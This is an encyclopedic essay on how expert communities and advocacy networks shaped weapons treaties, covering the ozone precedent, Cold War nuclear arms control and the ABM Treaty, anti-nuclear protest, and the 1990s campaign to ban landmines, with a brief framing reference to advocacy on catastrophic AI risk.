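# Expert and activist coalitions in weapons treaties, and advocacy on catastrophic AI risk

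## What an epistemic community is, and how weapons treaties are made

Weapons treaties are agreements in which states give up or limit a means of war. Governments negotiate and sign them and decide whether to obey them, but people outside government have influenced several of the best known. Physicists and strategists shaped nuclear arms control after 1945. Doctors, mine-clearers and human rights groups pushed for the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and a network of campaigners helped bring about the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Other campaigners now seek limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The AI safety community, a loose collection of researchers, funders, organisations and campaigners, presses governments to act on catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes mass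 death or a permanent loss of human control through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour.

All of these efforts raise the question of whether, and how, people without state power can change what states do with a dangerous technology. Political scientists have studied two means in detail, the authority of experts and the pressure of campaigners. Many weapons campaigns relied on an expert-activist coalition, in which specialists supply evidence and campaigners supply public and diplomatic pressure.

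### Experts as a political force

The standard account of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. An epistemic community, in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members share four things. The effort to protect the ozone layer, which Haas studied himself, gives an example of each:

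- values that give them a reason to act (the ozone layer shields people from harmful radiation and deserves protection);
- causal beliefs (chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone);
- standards of evidence, meaning agreed ways of weighing a claim (measurements of the atmosphere, models of its chemistry);
- a policy goal (regulate CFCs).

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists or come from one discipline. A whole profession is too broad to count as one. Economists share methods, but only a subgroup such as the Keynesians might also share a policy programme. Haas expected that these experts, unlike a lobby, would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs.

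Haas's explanation of why governments listen to an epistemic community runs from uncertainty through interpretation to institutionalisation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which breaks down ozone. Nobody could see the damage, and the forecasts were hard for an outsider to judge. Haas noted in his case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), that the stratosphere has at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes, of which most models used about 150 or fewer. The projections also depended heavily on the assumptions. If CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year, the predicted effects on public health were 90 percent greater than if they grew by 1.2 percent. Ministers faced a possible disaster, and this uncertainty left them unable to work out for themselves what was in their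 country's interest.

Experts then interpret the measurements, since a minister cannot work out what to do from measurements alone. They explain what causes what and which policy would help. Members of the ozone community, for example, gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both to write their policies.

Institutionalisation follows when the experts, or officials who share their view, hold posts that let them make it routine. A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists university chemists and a NASA physicist along with two senior US State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick led the American side in the talks that produced the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs. The protocol required its members to review the limits against regular scientific assessments,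 so the experts kept a role after the first alarm had passed. Haas and Emanuel Adler argued in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), the closing article of the same journal issue, that expert influence lasts mainly through such institutions.

### Campaigners, lobbies and movements

The standard account of the campaigners is Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders*. It defines an advocacy network as a cross-border network held together by shared values, whether or not its members are experts. Such networks have no army and little money, and Keck and Sikkink attributed their influence to "the power of their information, ideas, and strategies" (quoted in *A Bloodless War*, an E-International Relations essay on the landmine campaign). In their best-known example, the boomerang, activists whose own government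 represses or ignores them find allies abroad, who put pressure on that government from outside (summarised in Sikkink 2005, *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*).

| Group | What binds its members | Where its authority comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy goal | Recognised expertise |
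| Advocacy network | Values and a cause | Credible information, moral standing, allies abroad |
| Interest group | A common stake, often a material one | Money, members, economic weight |
| Protest movement | A grievance or conviction | Numbers and the capacity to disrupt |

Real disputes usually involve several of these groups at once. Haas's example is whaling, where whale scientists, managers of the whaling industry and environmental campaigners all tried to influence the same rules. In his scheme, members of an interest group or social movement may share goals without agreeing about cause and effect. Most people lack the professional credentials to join an epistemic community, but an advocacy network can recruit almost anyone, which gives it a wider reach.

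Campaigning across borders has become harder in some respects since the 1990s. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 130 countries that restrict non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funding. Opponents have also adopted campaigners' methods. CitizenGo, a right-wing petition organisation modelled on progressive ones, has 18 million members.

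### When governments listen, and whether it matters

Expert groups fail often enough that scholars have tried to work out when they succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, condensed the findings of earlier studies into a set of conditions. Experts are more likely to persuade when:

- the issue is new, complex or politically prominent, and decision makers are uncertain about it;
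- decision makers are unhappy with existing policy;
- the experts can reach all the top decision makers they need, and can anticipate what other players want;
- they arrive early enough to set the terms of debate, and work on the technical stages of a decision more than on broad political beliefs;
- rival networks are less united or less sure of their aims;
- the experts have high professional status and norms in common;
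- respected numerical data exist, and the problem concerns natural systems more than social ones;
- their goals fit the norms of the institutions they address.

Cross added a hypothesis to these, that a cohesive community persuades better than a divided one. She proposed measuring cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they hold, and how strong a common culture they have. Her examples come from European diplomacy. When capitals send senior military officers in a European Union committee firm instructions that go against an emerging consensus, the officers often stay away and let a deputy read the instructions out. Cross also played down the role of uncertainty. She thinks it is nearly constant in world politics, so it can give experts an opportunity to exert influence but doesn't predict how much they will have.

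The list is a useful checklist, but most of the research behind it concerned environmental, economic or European Union policy, and weapons are a harder case. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics whom Cross discusses, accepts that experts may dominate technical questions, including the details of how armies use force, but he doubts that leaders learn about the basic issues of international relations from experts.

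A more damaging objection is that governments may pick the experts who already agree with them. Haas acknowledged that leaders sometimes look for advice to justify a policy they want for political reasons, and that they can blame the advisers if it goes wrong. He replied that experts hired as cover do not always stay in that role, and may push policy towards ends their patrons never had in mind. That can happen, but each case has to be examined separately. When a government changes course after the experts arrive, they may have persuaded it, or they may only have given it a respectable reason for doing what it already wanted.

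Even the ozone story, usually told as a triumph of science, has this problem. Haas found that the experts mattered most because they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, and those two changed the situation for everyone else. So the experts, who had no power themselves, had their influence through the most powerful state and the biggest firm in the market. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, put more weight on the firms. He argued that because ozone depletion could be solved with technology, the companies that controlled the technology were central, although he granted that state regulation also pushed them. On that reading, the scientists identified the problem, and the prospect of substitutes made it cheap enough to solve. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different lessons for a weapon or technology that has no good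 substitute.

Haas's remedy was to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and to compare the same government before and after the experts became active. Few scholars have made these comparisons. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, traced 638 publications that cite Haas's article and found that few of them check for all four shared elements. Most use the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice. Experts also face rivals with credentials. Citing work by Jeremy Youde, Dunlop describes a "counter-epistemic community" in South Africa that offered a different explanation of AIDS and a radically different policy.

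Dunlop also took up the negotiation scholar James Sebenius's point that agreement among experts is seldom enough. Experts start with a natural coalition of people who believe them, and they have to bargain to turn it into a winning one. Groups with more political skill may have to do that bargaining for them. This is the best theoretical case for the expert-activist coalition, but an expert who joins a campaign may find it harder to withdraw when the evidence turns, as Haas expected experts to do.

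### From negotiation to binding law

Much disarmament diplomacy takes place in consensus forums, negotiating bodies in which any one state can block a decision. Examples include the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the meetings of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members add separate protocols on particular weapons. A consensus forum brings the main military powers into the negotiations but gives each of them a veto, so any agreed text tends to be one that the least willing participant can accept.

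States frustrated by this can negotiate elsewhere. In a stand-alone treaty process, willing governments set the aim in advance and invite states that accept it, and they can put disputed points to a vote. Canada launched such a process for landmines and Norway did so for cluster munitions. These became known as the Ottawa and Oslo processes, after the two capitals. The UN General Assembly can also convene a conference that no single state can block, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. Negotiators outside a consensus forum can write a stronger text, but the states that most want to keep the weapon may stay away.

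The forum also determines how much access campaigners get. Sikkink pointed out that international institutions vary widely. Bodies linked to the UN's Economic and Social Council let accredited organisations attend, and some let them speak, while the World Trade Organization had no such provisions when she wrote. She expected activism to have little chance where both domestic and international institutions are closed to campaigners. Where both are open, campaigners can work inside the institutions and keep up the pressure from outside. Hosts of a stand-alone process can decide how much access to allow.

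Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. A government first signs the treaty, which declares its intention to join and, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, in many countries after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it (40 for landmines, 30 for cluster munitions, 50 for the nuclear weapons ban). The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several have not ratified it. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and most treaties let them leave after giving notice.

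### Five levels of success

"The campaign succeeded" can therefore mean very different things. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Agenda: governments discuss the problem and open negotiations on it.
2. Text: negotiators adopt a treaty that does roughly what the campaign asked for.
3. Membership: states join, including those that make, hold or use the weapon.
4. Behaviour: states destroy stocks, stop production and refrain from use.
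5. Harm averted: fewer people die or suffer than would have done without the treaty.

Success at one level need not carry over to the next. A treaty can have more than a hundred members but hardly any of the main producers. Campaigners argue that a treaty can still improve the behaviour of states that never join. It can establish a norm, a shared expectation about what states may properly do, and it can stigmatise the weapon, making it so disreputable that even non-members face consequences for using it. But an army may also stop using a weapon because it has found a better one, and it is hard to tell the two reasons apart from outside.

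The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Anyone can compare a campaign's proposals with the final text, or count ratifications. Estimating harm averted requires guessing what armies would have done without the treaty. The estimate can even be negative if a ban pushes armies towards a substitute that injures as many people, or leaves a state that obeys it weaker against a neighbour that never signed.

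## Scientists, strategists and protesters in nuclear arms control, from 1945

Physicists started lobbying over the atomic bomb before the public knew it existed. In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, sent the War Department the Franck Report. It warned that the American monopoly would not last and that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control harder to agree on. The government used the bomb anyway. That autumn scientists from the project's laboratories formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and the Chicago group started a journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The scientists won an early victory in 1946, when Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian agency instead of the army.

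Their larger goal, international control, failed within the year. In March 1946 a State Department committee, relying heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed that an international authority run the dangerous stages of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, because inspectors alone could not catch all cheating. In June Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, presented a harder version, which some people now cite as a precedent for controlling AI. The United States would hand its weapons production to the authority, but only once the system worked, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. A UN commission backed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not go ahead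 without Soviet support.

The scientists raised the problem early, when it was new and frightening and ministers did not understand it, and those conditions usually favour experts. They were also right that the American monopoly would not last, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But any plan for international control left one side exposed during the transition, and neither government would accept that risk.

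After this failure, specialists and the public influenced nuclear policy in largely separate ways. Specialists worked as advisers and officials on the terms of a sound agreement, while protest groups pressed governments to negotiate.

### Why strategists came to value stability

The main study of the specialists is *The emergence of cooperation* by the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), which appeared in the same journal issue as Haas's article and uses its definition of an epistemic community. Adler set out to explain the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles. He argued that a group of American experts developed the idea behind the treaty, their government chose it as its negotiating position, and it then spread to Moscow.

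Unlike atmospheric chemists, who could measure the gases in the stratosphere, these experts had no data on how a war between two nuclear-armed sides would start, because there had never been one. As Adler pointed out, leaders' expectations therefore depended on theories and abstract models that only a small group of people knew how to make.

The first step was deterrence. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military's main purpose had been to win wars, and that from then on it "must be to avert them". William Borden, in a book from the same year, instead expected the two sides to spare each other's cities, fire at military targets and fight a war that one of them could win. This disagreement lasted throughout the Cold War.

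The second step came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In the 1950s the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied whether American bombers, and later missiles, would survive a surprise attack. He saw that a seemingly powerful force may be easy to destroy on the ground. Such a force invites an attack and gives its owner a reason to fire early, before losing it.

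The economist Thomas Schelling drew the conclusion that mattered most for diplomacy, that an agreement could be valuable even if it abolished no weapons, as long as it made striking first pointless. The strategists called this condition stability. Two enemies might each strike only because each feared that the other was about to. Each would then have an interest in the other's weapons being safe from attack, since a government that is sure it can retaliate can wait.

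Physicists reached a similar view through military studies. In the early 1950s twenty or more of them worked on Project Charles, which concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start at once. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was staff director of a later study, the 1957 Gaither report. It convinced him that no defence could protect the population as long as the Soviet Union kept up with American spending. President Eisenhower took a similar view of fighting a nuclear war, saying "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

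By 1960 the ideas had enough of a following that *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to them. The academy rushed out an enlarged edition, which sold 20,000 copies, unheard-of for such a specialist work. Many scientists who would have preferred outright disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg as saying that most senior officers found the theory odd. It seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim its forces at Soviet missiles, or defend its own cities even if it could.

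### Why a partial defence can be worse than none

An example with invented numbers shows how the strategists got to this conclusion. Take two countries with 1,000 missiles each, one warhead to a missile. Suppose that a surprise attack destroys 900 of the victim's missiles in their silos, and that 50 warheads landing on a country's cities are enough to ruin it. One country then buys interceptors, each of which always stops one warhead (real ones do much worse). This is how many enemy warheads land on that country:

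| Interceptors | If it strikes first | If it waits and the enemy fires everything at its cities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without interceptors, the country faces ruin whoever strikes first, so it has no reason to attack. With 100 interceptors, it escapes unharmed if it strikes first and faces ruin if it waits. Striking first spares it 900 warheads in both cases, but is a real temptation only in the second. A complete defence removes the temptation, but a country cannot build 1,000 interceptors without first having 100.

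The other country can do the same calculation. The 100 warheads it would have left after a surprise attack no longer deter anyone, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before it loses the rest. In calmer times it can build more missiles. If a surprise attack still destroyed nine in ten, it would need 2,000 missiles, 1,000 more than before, to have 200 left and get 100 of them past the 100 interceptors.

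Interceptors placed around missile silos have the opposite effect. If they save another 100 missiles from a surprise attack, 200 survive to retaliate, and a first strike becomes less attractive.

The argument depends on the assumption that a surprise attack can destroy most of the enemy's force, so it weakens as countries put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. It also applies only to large attacks. The 100 interceptors in the example would save everyone from an accidental launch or an attack by a country with 20 missiles. Advocates of missile defence have relied on this point ever since.

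### From Washington to Moscow

Members of the community gradually gained official posts, the step Haas called institutionalisation. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. From August 1958, a Committee of Principals that included the president's science adviser and the secretaries of state and defense settled arms control policy. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser and in 1961 set up a permanent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, hired analysts from RAND and came to think that each side built weapons in response to the other's, with what he called a "mad momentum".

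Persuading the Soviet government was harder. In early talks Western delegates often expected to convince their counterparts by logical argument, but Soviet planners showed little interest in the technical approach. Scientists also had a private channel, the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name and brought together researchers from both blocs. Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's permission to attend, and Evangelista (1995) traces one such request in *The paradox of state strength*, using documents he found in the party's former archive. In January 1960 the physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disputes in the official talks on nuclear testing. The Soviet Academy of Sciences then asked to send a delegation, addressing its request to the party's Central Committee, whose Secretariat considered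 it in February. The party's control over who attended also gave it some interest in what they heard.

The specific argument about missile defence reached Soviet scientists at the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, where the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on it. That November the Soviet army paraded what looked like an anti-missile system through Moscow. From 1965 a smaller Soviet-American study group, run by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years. Soviet leaders did not accept the argument at once. When McNamara made the case to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and offence was not. Yet Soviet military writers had already begun to debate their doctrine in 1964 and 1965, and by 1971 the idea that a country needs sufficient forces, not superior ones, was close to official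 policy.

Meanwhile, experts in the United States had publicly fallen out with the government they advised. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a light missile defence at 17 sites, which it presented as protection against China. An unusual number of scientists testified against it in Congress. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about ninety percent of the scientists who spoke publicly on such matters opposed it. In 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos, and the Senate let it go ahead after the vice-president broke a tied vote.

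The treaty that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 followed the strategists' logic closely. It forbade a nationwide defence but allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

The experts' share of the credit is less clear than the resemblance suggests. Adler himself listed other reasons for the Soviet leaders to sign. They believed the Americans were ahead in the technology, worried about missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, wanted formal parity and better relations, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the search for stability cannot explain why the talks began or how they went. It says both superpowers used arms control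 to contain challenges to their joint dominance, fearing that such challenges could lead to war between them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty could win support because it limited weapons, promised stability, and led some of its American backers to expect an advantage for their own side.

These accounts explain why the governments wanted a deal, and Adler's explains why they signed this one. Without some theory, it is hard to see why two enemies should each agree to leave their cities undefended, and Kosygin's reply shows how strange the idea sounded to an intelligent politician who had not absorbed that theory. The experts probably did not create the wish for an agreement, but without them the two governments might well have signed a different one or none.

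Evangelista's work on the 1980s is a better test because it makes the kind of comparison Haas had asked for. In a book-length study, he compared Soviet decisions on issues where foreign scientists and their Soviet contacts were active with decisions on issues where they were not. He concluded that this cross-border community had considerable success, including on nuclear testing and on the Soviet response to American plans for missile defence in space. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests for about eighteen months from August 1985. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, the scientists could campaign more freely but achieved less. When a few leaders had decided everything, scientists found it hard to reach them, but those who did could see their policies carried out.

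### What protest changed

The public had no comparable channel. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) looked back on his studies of three waves of American protest: against nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s, against missile defence in the late 1960s, and for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. Knopf, who had joined the freeze movement as a student, concluded that protest can determine whether governments negotiate, and sometimes on what subject, but has little effect on the details once serious talks begin.

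The test-ban movement is his example of protest determining the subject of arms talks. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout, and in 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1957 American campaigners founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace, a scheme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Protest at home and abroad led his administration to accept that talks would have to put testing first, and they began in 1958. Officials who already favoured a test ban could cite public concern when arguing for one inside the government.

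The campaigners wanted to end all nuclear tests, but the 1963 treaty banned them only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil, to tell the tests from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Demonstrators had little to offer on that technical question, but they were useful again afterwards, when Kennedy worked with the magazine editor Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to build public support for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

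*From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer, describes the reaction to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which one conservative columnist called "euphoria". Many people saw the treaty as the first step towards ending the nuclear danger altogether, but the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty did prevent harm by ending most of the fallout. But fallout was the part of the danger that reached people's milk and children, and public interest in nuclear weapons declined once it had gone.

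The protests against missile defence make a weaker case. Residents near some proposed Sentinel sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and their anger helped scientists find allies in the Senate. But strategic arms talks were already on the agenda when Nixon took office. He tried to delay them to gain leverage over Moscow, but pressure from Congress and leaks from officials pushed him back towards negotiating, so protest mostly restored an existing policy.

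The freeze movement drew the largest crowds. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who had founded her own research institute, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot and was backed by analysis. On 12 June 1982 about three-quarters of a million people marched to Central Park in New York. *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, ranks this as the country's largest protest rally. Neither superpower ever adopted a freeze. Reagan had planned to modernise the American arsenal before opening talks, but Knopf found that the movement made his administration open them earlier and hurry to prepare proposals.

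Protest in Western Europe may have achieved more. About five million people demonstrated in the autumn of 1983 against the deployment of American medium-range missiles, according to the History News Network. That October Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech calling for a nuclear-free world. The protests were not the only possible cause. Before the October conversation, Reagan had watched a television film about nuclear war, which depressed him, and in the January speech he said that the American build-up had put the country in its strongest position in years. The 1987 treaty that removed the missiles is a partial exception to Knopf's rule about terms, because the West German left had demanded "zero" before Reagan adopted it in 1981, when some of his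 officials expected Moscow to refuse.

### How far the evidence on protest goes

Case studies like these are open to the objection that the researcher picked the famous ones, so Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also tested statistically what predicted American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. In a multivariate analysis, the level of protest against nuclear weapons remained a significant predictor when the military balance, relations with Moscow and the American economy were held constant.

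That result makes it harder to dismiss protest as unimportant, but it rests on only a handful of Cold War decisions to open strategic talks, all by one country, and a few of them can change it. Protesters and presidents may also respond to the same alarms in ways that a measure of relations with Moscow misses. Politicians can also influence protest. The political scientist Michael Heaney compared the nuclear policies in American party platforms with media coverage of anti-nuclear protest. His results are consistent with the Democratic Party responding to protest, and protest responding to the Republican Party. If hawkish governments provoke protest and later soften for other reasons, the protest will look more effective than it was.

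The limit on protesters' influence over terms seems easier to explain. A crowd can demand that a government do something about nuclear war more easily than it can demand seven inspections a year instead of three, and the other government has to accept the number in any case. Experts were strongest when the terms were being settled. In the best cases, the two groups made up for each other's weaknesses without becoming a single coalition. SANE's vision of peace differed radically from the arms controllers', and it helped them only on some occasions.

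### Factions, respectability and the loss of the treaties

Adler described the expert community as several factions that held together mainly against common rivals, such as people who thought a nuclear war could be won. The RAND economists treated war as a formal problem, with a detachment that shocked some scientists. The alliance split over missile defence. Wohlstetter, whose studies had made vulnerability the central worry, testified for the Safeguard system in 1969, arguing that it would protect American missiles. His opponents thought that the Soviet threat to those missiles was exaggerated and that the system would not work. Both camps reasoned from the same theory but disagreed about the facts, so members of Congress could find a credentialed expert to support either vote.

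Critics on the left complained, more fundamentally, that arms control made the arms race respectable. Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's disarmament delegation, argued in the 1970s that the superpowers negotiated to manage their rivalry and had no intention of ending it. A good deal of evidence supports this. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the test ban by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The 1972 agreements limited missiles but let each side put more warheads on each one, and both did. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that earlier talk of general disarmament had been "fantasy and pretense". The arms controllers' defence is that they never aimed at abolition, and that a stable rivalry is far better than an unstable one. That is right if their theory is right, but nobody wants to test the theory's main prediction, which is about when leaders would start a nuclear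 war.

The freeze movement unintentionally contributed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan announced in March 1983. The plan was for defences, partly in space, that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Reagan took over the movement's moral language, and much of its momentum, to promote the kind of system that arms controllers had opposed for fifteen years.

That system never materialised, but the wish for missile defence outlasted the Cold War and eventually the ABM Treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of American withdrawal, which took effect in June 2002. He repeated the old argument that the country needed protection from small attacks, now with North Korea and Iran in mind. Defenders of the treaty had warned of a new arms race, but none followed at first. The United States and Russia quickly concluded the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which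 committed each to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, credits leftover goodwill for this and calls the Moscow Treaty arguably the high point of strategic arms control. In 2018, however, Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

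New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, was the last to limit the two largest nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

By then both forces behind the earlier treaties, expert influence and public protest, had weakened. Haas and Adler had expected expert influence to last through institutions, but Congress and the Clinton administration had folded the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department in 1999. The public had mostly turned to other things. The sociologist David Meyer describes nuclear weapons as an issue that slides in and out of public attention, and the campaign that produced the 2017 treaty banning them worked mainly in countries that have none. Protesters had been good at forcing governments to start talks, but no movement as large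 as the freeze existed to force new ones.

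## The campaign to ban landmines, 1991 to 1997

Most of the people who started the campaign against anti-personnel landmines had encountered the weapon in their work as surgeons, mine-clearers, human rights lawyers or staff of charities that fitted artificial legs. The campaign never drew crowds like the freeze movement's. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off, usually by stepping on it or catching a tripwire. Almost every army stockpiled them. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) points out that as late as 1994 every government accepted that these mines were legal. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning them.

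### An ordinary weapon and its victims

Armies used minefields to delay attackers long enough for artillery and tanks to hit them. In the long wars in Cambodia, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan, governments and rebels also laid mines on paths, in fields and around wells, often to drive villagers away or control them. The warring sides seldom left usable maps, and the mines stayed active for decades, so farmers and returning refugees found them by stepping on them.

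Surgeons at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral Geneva body that treats the war wounded and promotes the laws of war, saw mine injuries in their hospitals. In 1991 one of them, Robin Coupland, reported with a colleague in the *British Medical Journal* that a buried mine tears off the foot and drives soil and scraps of shoe up into the leg, so the surgeon has to amputate well above the visible wound. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) reports that one person in 236 was an amputee in Cambodia, compared with one in 22,000 in the United States.

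In 1991 two American organisations, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, published a report on Cambodia that called for a ban. Its researchers included Rae McGrath, a former British army engineer who had founded the Mines Advisory Group, a mine-clearing charity. In October 1992 these three groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) with the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, the German medical charity medico international, and Handicap International, which made artificial limbs. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign. By 1999 the ICBL had more than 1,400 member groups, according to Rutherford.

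The ICRC, which normally avoids public campaigns, held its own meetings of experts. In February 1994 it came out for a total ban.

### Price's four techniques

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price identified four techniques that people without power had used to change how states prepare for war, a matter governments usually reserve for themselves.

One of the campaign's methods was spreading information. Armies count their own dead, but almost nobody had counted farmers killed by mines after a war. Aid workers and doctors collected hospital records and also surveyed villages, because about half of all victims died before reaching a hospital.

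Campaigners also found allies in government. The veterans' foundation worked with the American senator Patrick Leahy, and in 1992 Congress banned exports of anti-personnel mines for a year, later extending the ban. Campaigners elsewhere could then ask why their own governments still allowed the trade. By the end of 1995, 23 countries had banned exports.

Price calls the third technique grafting, which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. The laws of war required armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and forbade weapons that cause suffering out of proportion to their military purpose. Campaigners argued that mines break both rules, the first because a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. They also compared mines with weapons that were already widely condemned. The ICRC estimated that mines had probably killed and injured more people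 in fifty years than nuclear and chemical weapons combined.

Military lawyers had a good reply to this. A rifle can also kill a child, but the law punishes the soldier who misuses it and does not ban rifles. They argued that mines are likewise unlawful only when laid carelessly, and that an army that fences and maps its minefields does nothing wrong. The campaign therefore needed to show that armies do not take these precautions in practice.

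The last technique was to ask governments to show why they needed mines, a method that Price compared to Socratic questioning. Normally a weapon's critics have to prove that it is unacceptable. At a meeting the ICRC convened in January 1994, military experts from various countries agreed unanimously that mines were legitimate, that their own armies used them responsibly and that no alternative existed. Hardly any government backed such claims with evidence. The ICRC found no systematic study of whether anti-personnel mines had worked in past wars, so it commissioned one.

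### What the Red Cross study found

The 1996 study, better known by its subtitle *Friend or Foe?*, was written mainly by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier. He had been a combat engineer and weapons researcher, and then the UN's senior adviser on mine clearance. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 to see whether armies had used mines as their own rules required and whether the mines had helped them. He drew on published histories, his own visits to mined countries and other officers' experience.

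The evidence on the first question was strong. Almost everywhere, someone failed to record the mines, someone lost the maps, or villagers took the fences for their own use. Even NATO members, whose rules require armies to fence and map minefields, had not reliably done so in guerrilla wars. The main exception was the wars between India and Pakistan. Both armies were disciplined, the fighting was short, and much of the mined land was valuable farmland, so they mapped their minefields and cleared them soon afterwards.

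On usefulness, Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had done much to decide the outcome:

- In Rhodesia, guerrillas with shovels crossed a belt of mines 25 metres wide in about two hours. The army widened it to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, and they still got through.
- In Kuwait in 1991, Iraq had laid an estimated nine million mines of all types. An American division that expected to need 18 hours to break through did it in two.
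- In 1988 South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia, because it would have taken months to lay and an enemy could have driven round it in half an hour.

Mines also caused casualties in the armies that used them. In Korea and Vietnam, troops walked into their own side's badly marked minefields, and the enemy dug up American mines and used them against American forces. Mines were most effective against civilians. In Mozambique, a rumour of mines kept the 10,000 people of the Mapulenge area away for four years. A clearance team worked there for three months and found four mines.

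In February 1996 eight officers from eight countries met in Geneva and agreed unanimously that the harm the mines did far outweighed their limited military value. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries supported the conclusions.

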